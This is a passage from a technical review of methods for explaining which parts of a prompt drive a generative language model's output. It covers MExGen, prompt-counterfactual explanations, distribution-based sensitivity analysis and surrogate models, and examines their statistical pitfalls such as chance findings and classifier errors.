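Later methods usually explain the model's own output, as *ContextCite* (2024) and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) do. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) use the average log-probability of the model's original output when they have access to the model's probabilities. This is close to adding up LERG_S's scores over a reply, except that the target text is different. The only two earlier methods they describe as closely related to theirs come from software libraries, and neither is LERG.

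They also object to explanations with separate scores for every output token, because the user has to select a token first and each part of the input gets several scores. For a 30-word prompt and a 20-word reply, LERG would produce 600 scores. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) still uses a table of such scores, which it displays as an interactive heatmap with a written summary of the strongest connections.

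Another criticism concerns prompt words that can stand in for each other. *XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". The model can infer either "doctor" or "patient" from the other, so leave-one-out can rank "his" above both, much as it gave "superb" and "wonderful" scores of zero. XPrompt therefore searches for a group of words whose joint removal lowers the probability of the output most. LERG_S, like other Shapley-style methods, has less of this problem, but when at least half of the prompt is kept, only a minority of samples lack both "doctor" and "patient".

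*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes a software library and recommends replacing words with natural alternatives, such as other common first names for "Dave", instead of deleting them. The library also lets users choose the output text to explain.

It is uncertain whether sampled Shapley values work as well on newer models as on those used to test LERG. In *SyntaxShap*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) kept the highest-scoring half of a sentence and measured how much probability the ten most likely next words lost. With GPT-2, sampled Shapley values did far better than random scores on all three datasets, with losses of 0.25 to 0.28 against 0.50 to 0.58. With Mistral 7B, a larger model from 2023, they did worse than random scores on all three (0.68 to 0.79 against 0.57 to 0.71). The result doesn't apply directly to LERG_S, because these Shapley values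 explained probabilities rather than log-probabilities and covered only a single next word. It is still a good reason to repeat LERG's tests before using the method on a current model.

In longer conversations, the prompt includes the chatbot's earlier replies. LERG would treat these like any other part of the prompt, even if the user's first message had caused them. *Tokengeist* (2026) distinguishes turns that the model generated from turns that come from outside, such as the user's messages, and traces part of a reply back through the conversation.

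*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also tests explanations differently. The model generates one text from only the selected sentences and another from the input without them. An explanation is good if the first text preserves the content of the original output and the second does not. In LERG's perplexity tests, the model generates no new text, so they cannot show whether it would have generated a different output. Because a new text may express the same content in different words, the 2026 method uses another model to check whether one text follows from the other.

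## Explaining the meaning or the sentiment of a whole generated text

Many language models run on a company's servers and return only text. If such a model writes a gloomy story, the user can't see how probable that story was, and the same prompt may produce a cheerful one the next time. To apply a removal method, the user has to turn each text into a number with a scalarizer, then separate the effect of a change to the prompt from the ordinary variation between runs.

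### Scalarizers

MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, works with several scalarizers. One is the average log-probability of the original output. Computing it requires the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, because removing parts of the prompt can make the original words so unlikely that they drop out of a list of top candidates.

If only text comes back, the model writes a new output for each altered prompt, and MExGen measures how similar it is to the original output. The researchers tried several measures:

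- the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning;
- BERTScore, which pairs up similar words in the two texts, using vectors that reflect each word's context;
- BARTScore, the average log-probability that a separate language model gives to the original output after reading the new one;
- entailment, the log-odds that one text follows from the other according to a separate model.

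The score for a match in meaning between two texts is the geometric mean of two entailment probabilities, one for each direction. For example, "The film is charming but slow" entails "The film is charming", but the reverse does not hold. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, their geometric mean is 0.22 and the log-odds are −1.3, so a one-sided match gets a low score.

These measures explain a text's meaning, but the prompt words that most affect its meaning may not be the ones that most affect its sentiment. Take the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Without "dog", the model might write an equally gloomy story about a lighthouse that has little else in common with the original. Without "horrible", it might write a happy story about a dog. A similarity measure could then rank "dog" above "horrible". It also can't show whether a word made the story more positive or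 more negative. To explain sentiment, the scalarizer should be a sentiment score for the output, such as a classifier's log-odds.

### From sentences to phrases

Long prompts take many model runs to explain because every altered version requires another run. MExGen scores whole sentences first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones (at most three in the summarization experiments) into phrases of up to ten words and scores everything again. One of its algorithms, C-LIME, uses ten altered versions per unit (a sentence or phrase), so an article of twenty sentences needs 200 runs at first. If three sentences then split into four phrases each, there are 29 units and another 290 runs, for a total of 490. Splitting all twenty sentences this way from the start would take 800.

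C-LIME fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but removes at most three units at a time, so its samples stay close to the original text. A typical LIME sample is missing half the words. MExGen's other main algorithm calculates local Shapley values. To score a sentence, it considers only the two sentences before it and the two after it, and removes at most two of these neighbours at once. Computation therefore grows linearly with the length of the text, but the algorithm can miss redundancy. If an article states a fact in its first sentence and repeats it in its last, the algorithm never removes both, so both may score close to zero.

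Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with two methods from software libraries. PartitionSHAP groups neighbouring tokens and gives every token in a group the same score. CaptumLIME is a version of LIME that the researchers built with the Captum library. They removed the highest-scoring parts of the input and measured how far the scalarizer's value fell. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for the first 20% of tokens, and a larger area is better. XSum and CNN/Daily Mail contain news articles for summarizing, and SQuAD contains questions about short passages.

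| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | Local Shapley | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, DistilBART | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSum, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

C-LIME always beat PartitionSHAP, but by a wide margin only with DistilBART, a small summarization model. The paper says C-LIME consistently did best, although local Shapley values beat it on CNN/Daily Mail with DistilBART. Even leave-one-out on MExGen's units beat PartitionSHAP by a wide margin with DistilBART, so much of C-LIME's advantage there probably comes from dividing the text into sentences and phrases.

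CaptumLIME was tested only with DistilBART on XSum, because it needs the model's probabilities and did not support Flan-T5-Large. It received the same sentences and phrases as C-LIME, which makes this a fairer comparison of the algorithms. CaptumLIME still did worse, which suggests that staying close to the original text helps when the number of runs is limited.

Explanations usually did best when tested with the same scalarizer used to produce them. Those based on log-probability also did well under the other scalarizers, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability where it is available. Among the alternatives, BERTScore gave the rankings most similar to those from log-probability.

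ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) also fits a linear surrogate to the probability of the model's response. Its surrogate is sparse, so most parts of the context get a weight of zero. This suits a response that depends on a few passages and gives the reader a short list, whereas C-LIME gives every unit a weight and can rank them all. Because ContextCite explains the probability of the exact response, it needs the model's probabilities as well as the returned text, and it can't isolate the response's sentiment.

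### What 88 practitioners preferred

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations of ten XSum summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Participants chose which of two explanations better showed how the model had produced the summary:

| Explanations compared | BERTScore | Log-probability | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| With C-LIME | 54.5% | 35.2% | 10.2% |
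| With local Shapley values | 60.2% | 34.1% | 5.7% |

Participants chose BERTScore 57% of the time across both rows, with a confidence interval from 50% to 65%. Counting "identical" as a vote against BERTScore makes the test stricter. But the interval is about as wide as it would be for 176 independent answers, although each person answered twice. Participants also rated C-LIME above local Shapley values, but the difference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP was not significant.

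The researchers conclude that in some cases nothing may be lost by having access only to text. The study supports this for how convincing the explanations look, but participants saw only an article, a summary and highlights, so they could not find out which sentences the model had used. BERTScore compares meanings, so it may highlight passages that a person would link to the summary, even if log-probability is a better guide to the model's behaviour.

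### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

MExGen generates one output for each altered prompt. If the model samples words at random, a new output can differ from the original even when the prompt hasn't changed. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) account for this variation by generating several outputs and combining their scores. They treat the language model and a classifier that scores its outputs as a single system, then look for the parts of the prompt that push the combined score over a threshold. They adapted this search from methods that find edits that change a classifier's label.

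Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the original prompt several times, usually ten, and score each output. Stop if the combined score doesn't exceed the threshold.
2. Replace one word or sentence of the prompt with underscores, run the new prompt the same number of times and combine the scores. Repeat this for every word or sentence.
3. If masking a single part brings the score below the threshold, report that part as an explanation.
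4. Try combinations of the remaining parts, starting with the smallest and most promising. If a combination works, report it and skip every larger combination that contains it.
5. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

The user chooses how to combine the scores. The average suits someone who wants stories to be positive in general, while someone worried about rare toxic outputs would measure how often they occur.

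Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2 and the prompt about a horrible dog story. In 100 runs, the stories ranged from very negative to very positive, with an average sentiment below zero. When they removed "horrible" and ran the prompt another 100 times, the average rose above zero, so "horrible" is an explanation. Many of the new stories were still negative. If the user had required very negative stories to be rare, the algorithm might have returned a different explanation or none.

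The explanation is local because it concerns one prompt, but it describes a tendency across many outputs. It does not show that a particular gloomy story would have been cheerful without "horrible" in the prompt, since the original prompt also produces some cheerful stories.

### The story study

For longer prompts, Goethals and colleagues masked sentences instead of words. They ran each prompt ten times with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B and averaged the negative sentiment of the stories, with a threshold of zero. One prompt contains a mock argument about the right to own dogs. Llama's stories for it averaged 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. Masking two sentences, which call it immoral to infringe on dog ownership or to use coercion against someone's dog, lowered the average to 0.00. Another ten runs could easily give an average on either side of the threshold.

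The researchers then tested whether the explanations were useful for editing prompts. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased either the sentences that the algorithm had identified or the same number of randomly chosen sentences, and OLMo wrote new stories:

| Prompts | Average negative sentiment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Random sentences paraphrased | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Identified sentences paraphrased | 0.28 | 0.34 |

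Random paraphrasing produced 0.08 of the 0.11 improvement. Goethals and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini tends to rephrase text more positively. Their selection of prompts may also have contributed. They chose prompts with negative average sentiment, and some of those probably scored unusually high by chance. If the 0.39 comes from the same runs, the average would probably fall even if OLMo ran the original prompts again.

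The remaining difference of 0.03 is weak evidence for the explanations. With two independent groups and standard deviations this large, each group would need over 1,000 prompts for this difference to be statistically significant. Comparing both paraphrases of the same prompt could reduce this number. In 31.6% of cases, the random sentence was also part of an explanation, which makes the two groups more alike. Paraphrasing is also a poor test of these explanations because it keeps a sentence's meaning. If that meaning makes the stories gloomy, a good paraphrase should too.

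### How many explanations chance would produce

Goethals and colleagues describe their explanations as correct because the masked parts do cause the outputs. But with only ten runs, the algorithm can report parts that make no difference. Suppose a prompt truly produces negative stories 60% of the time, and a word counts as an explanation if masking it leaves at most four negative stories in ten. Masking an irrelevant word leaves the rate at 60%, but ten runs will still contain four or fewer negative stories about 17% of the time. If the prompt has twelve irrelevant words, about two will count as explanations.

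Searching for combinations adds more false explanations. The ten remaining words form 45 pairs, and seven or eight of these should pass by chance. Given enough time, the algorithm could therefore report five explanations for a prompt in which no word matters.

The study of political leaning uses counts over ten runs, whereas the story study uses average sentiment. The story study has a similar problem because of how sentiment is scored. The scorer, from the NLTK library, adds up values from a word list, adjusted for things like negation, and divides the total T by √(T² + 15). A story with a total of −16, equal to about eight strongly negative words, scores −0.97. Most long stories therefore score close to +1 or −1, and the average of ten crosses zero when about half of them change sign.

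The simplest control is to run the unchanged prompt many times, in groups of ten, and count how often a group falls below the threshold. This shows how often the algorithm would report a word that has no effect. Any word that passes should then be tested on new runs, because the runs that selected it are likely to exaggerate its effect. If a prompt's true rate of negative stories is 60%, 100 runs will yield fewer than 50 negative stories less than 2% of the time. Testing all twelve words this way would take 1,200 runs. If none of the words matter, using 100 runs only for those that pass the first test would take about 320 runs in total and leave a false explanation in about one prompt in thirty.

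Rare outputs need even more runs. For toxicity, the researchers ran each version 100 times and required fewer than five toxic outputs. One of their prompts gave six toxic outputs with OLMo. If that prompt's true rate is 6%, an irrelevant word passes this test by chance about 28% of the time.

Chance doesn't explain all the odd results. In the political study, OLMo received the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", and the classifier labelled eight of its ten articles right-leaning. Masking any one of five words, including "to", reduced this to one or none. Even if the true rate were 60%, one or fewer out of ten would occur only about once in 600 tests. The change is probably real, but it may come from the underscores that replace the masked word rather than the loss of "to". Any gap in a headline might make a small model write a different kind of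 text. To check this, one could insert underscores without removing a word, or replace words with neutral alternatives.

There is better evidence that the explanations are informative on average. Goethals and colleagues listed the twenty words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in prompts. When they gave OLMo 100 new headlines rich in these words, 49.8% of its articles were right-leaning, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%. False explanations for individual prompts matter less here because they tend to involve different words each time.

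Even so, any words typical of right-leaning prompts might do better than random headlines. The toxicity study used a stricter comparison: new prompts built from words in the explanations produced toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from random words in the same offending prompts. The general rate was 0.6%, so most of the increase came from choosing the right prompts rather than from identifying the right words in them.

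### Errors of the classifier

More runs can't correct a mistake that the classifier makes consistently. If r is the true share of negative stories, the classifier labels this share negative:

$$q = r\,t + (1-r)\,f$$

where t is the share of negative stories that it catches and f is the share of other stories that it wrongly labels negative. Suppose 20% of a model's stories are negative whether or not the prompt contains the word "haunted", and the classifier catches 90% of them. It also mislabels half of the other stories when they are about haunted houses, because they mention ghosts and screams, but only 10% when they aren't. It then labels 58% of the stories negative with "haunted" in the prompt and 26% without. With a threshold of 50%, "haunted" is an explanation, although it has no effect on how many stories are negative.

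Errors that are equally common in both sets of stories distort the result less. If the classifier detects 80% of negative stories and mislabels 20% of the others, a real fall from 60% to 20% is measured as a fall from 56% to 32%. Having people label a sample of stories from both the original and the masked prompt would show which kind of error is present, because t and f could then be estimated separately for each prompt. One can also delete "ghost" from finished stories and rerun only the classifier. If the labels change although a reader would judge the stories the same, the error comes from the classifier.

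The dog story needs this kind of check too. GPT-2 might repeat the word "horrible" from the prompt in an otherwise cheerful story, and a classifier that relies heavily on individual words could label the story negative. Goethals and colleagues apply the classifier only to the output, so the prompt's words don't affect the score unless GPT-2 copies them.

If a model writes gloomy stories whatever the prompt, masking words in the prompt won't make them less gloomy, so the algorithm will find no explanation. Goethals and colleagues point out that this result is still informative, because it suggests that the cause lies in the model.

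### Comparing distributions of outputs

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, include a comparison with the unchanged prompt in their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis. For each word, they generate one set of outputs from the original prompt and another from a prompt in which a word with a similar embedding takes its place. They then compare the sets using energy distance:

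$$E = 2A - B - C$$

The energy distance is 2A − B − C, where A is the average distance between outputs from different sets, B is the average distance within the original set, and C is the average distance within the new set. If outputs from the same prompt differ by 0.4 on average and those from different prompts by 0.5, the energy distance is 0.2. If the replacement changes nothing, all three averages should be about equal and the result should be close to zero. The method also gives a p-value, which indicates how easily random variation could produce the difference.

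In an example about a clinical decision, Rauba and colleagues highlight the five words with the largest effects and find that none is statistically significant. Goethals and colleagues' algorithm doesn't test for significance, so it could report some of these words as explanations. However, Rauba and colleagues average the p-values over several replacements, which can hide a real effect. For example, p-values of 0.001 and 0.60 average to 0.30.

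They also report that seven language models rank the importance of words very differently, and take this as evidence that the method detects differences between models. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14. If many of the effects are too small to distinguish from chance, the rankings would disagree even for two similar models. Running the analysis twice on the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

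Comparing distributions can reveal changes that an average hides. A prompt that produces only neutral stories has the same average sentiment as one that produces equal numbers of very positive and very negative stories. To detect the difference, one would compare the stories' sentiment scores instead of their embeddings. The choice of replacement words also matters. The word closest to "horrible" may be "terrible", which would probably lead to equally gloomy stories. "Horrible" would then appear unimportant even if removing it made most of the stories cheerful.

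In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) make small edits to the prompt, measure the distance between the original output and each new one, and fit a weighted linear surrogate, as LIME does. A single heatmap then shows the estimated influence of every word in the prompt. The researchers tested the method on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1, and report that Claude 2.1 had the highest fidelity and GPT-3.5 the most consistent output.

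gSMILE measures changes with Word Mover's Distance, the smallest total distance that the words of one text have to move in embedding space to become the words of the other. The measure recognises that "film" and "movie" are close, but it ignores word order. "Not good, but charming" and "Good, but not charming" contain the same words, so their distance is zero, although the verdicts differ. Like the other distances, it also has no direction, so a high score doesn't show whether a prompt word made the output more positive or more negative.

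### Probabilities and learned surrogates

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the need to generate new outputs by using the model's probabilities for one response r. The score of prompt token i is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{v} P(r \mid p_{i \to v})\, P(v \mid p_{-i})}$$

The denominator averages the response's probability over every token v that could fill the same position, weighted by the model's probability of v given the rest of the prompt. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.020 with "horrible" in the prompt, 0.010 with "sad" and 0.001 with "funny", and these words have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The average is 0.0075, so "horrible" scores log(0.020/0.0075), or about 0.98.

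This resembles input marginalization, except that the replacement probabilities come from the model under study instead of BERT. It probably shares that method's weakness with predictable words, since tokens with scores near zero were usually easy to guess from context.

The method has no settings to tune, and negative scores can suggest improvements to a prompt. In one test, a Llama model with about a billion parameters gave a confused answer to a question about a space probe. The second half of the word "Passage", which introduced the text in the prompt, had a negative score, and the model ranked a token from "Sentence" higher. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" made the answer more coherent. The experiments cover only seven prompts and eight models with under two billion parameters. The score also applies to one exact response, so it doesn't show how a word affects the sentiment of other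 texts the model might write.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* moves most of the cost into training. The researchers collect many prompts and responses from a language model and train a surrogate to give each pair an energy, which should be low for real pairs and high for mismatched ones. Training minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau} + \sum e^{-E(x',y')/\tau}}$$

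where (x, y) is a real pair, the sum covers the mismatched pairs, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in energy. With τ = 1, an energy of 1 for the real pair and 3 for each of two mismatched pairs, the fraction is 0.79. Training pushes it towards 1.

A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that have low energy with a chosen output sentence, so that the unselected ones have high energy with it. Once trained, this network can explain a response without running the language model again. For example, a user could apply it to the harsh final sentence of a story to look for the prompt sentences that led to it.

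The surrogate's accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers chose the mismatched pairs. They tested whether it preferred the true source of an output sentence to an unrelated claim about the same topic. When they trained it only to distinguish the model's responses from those of people or other models, it was right 57.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding pairs made from mismatched fragments of prompts and responses raised this to 95.4%.

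For responses by GPT-4o-mini, the finished method's top sentence was among Gemini 2.5 Flash's highest-rated sentences 75% of the time. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, since Gemini also had to judge which prompt sentences mattered. The surrogate learns mainly from which sentences occur together, so it might select a sentence that matches the output's topic even if deleting that sentence would not change the output. Sending shortened prompts to the language model during training and updating the surrogate with the new responses can reduce this risk, but this step is optional and brings back some of the language-model calls that the surrogate avoids.
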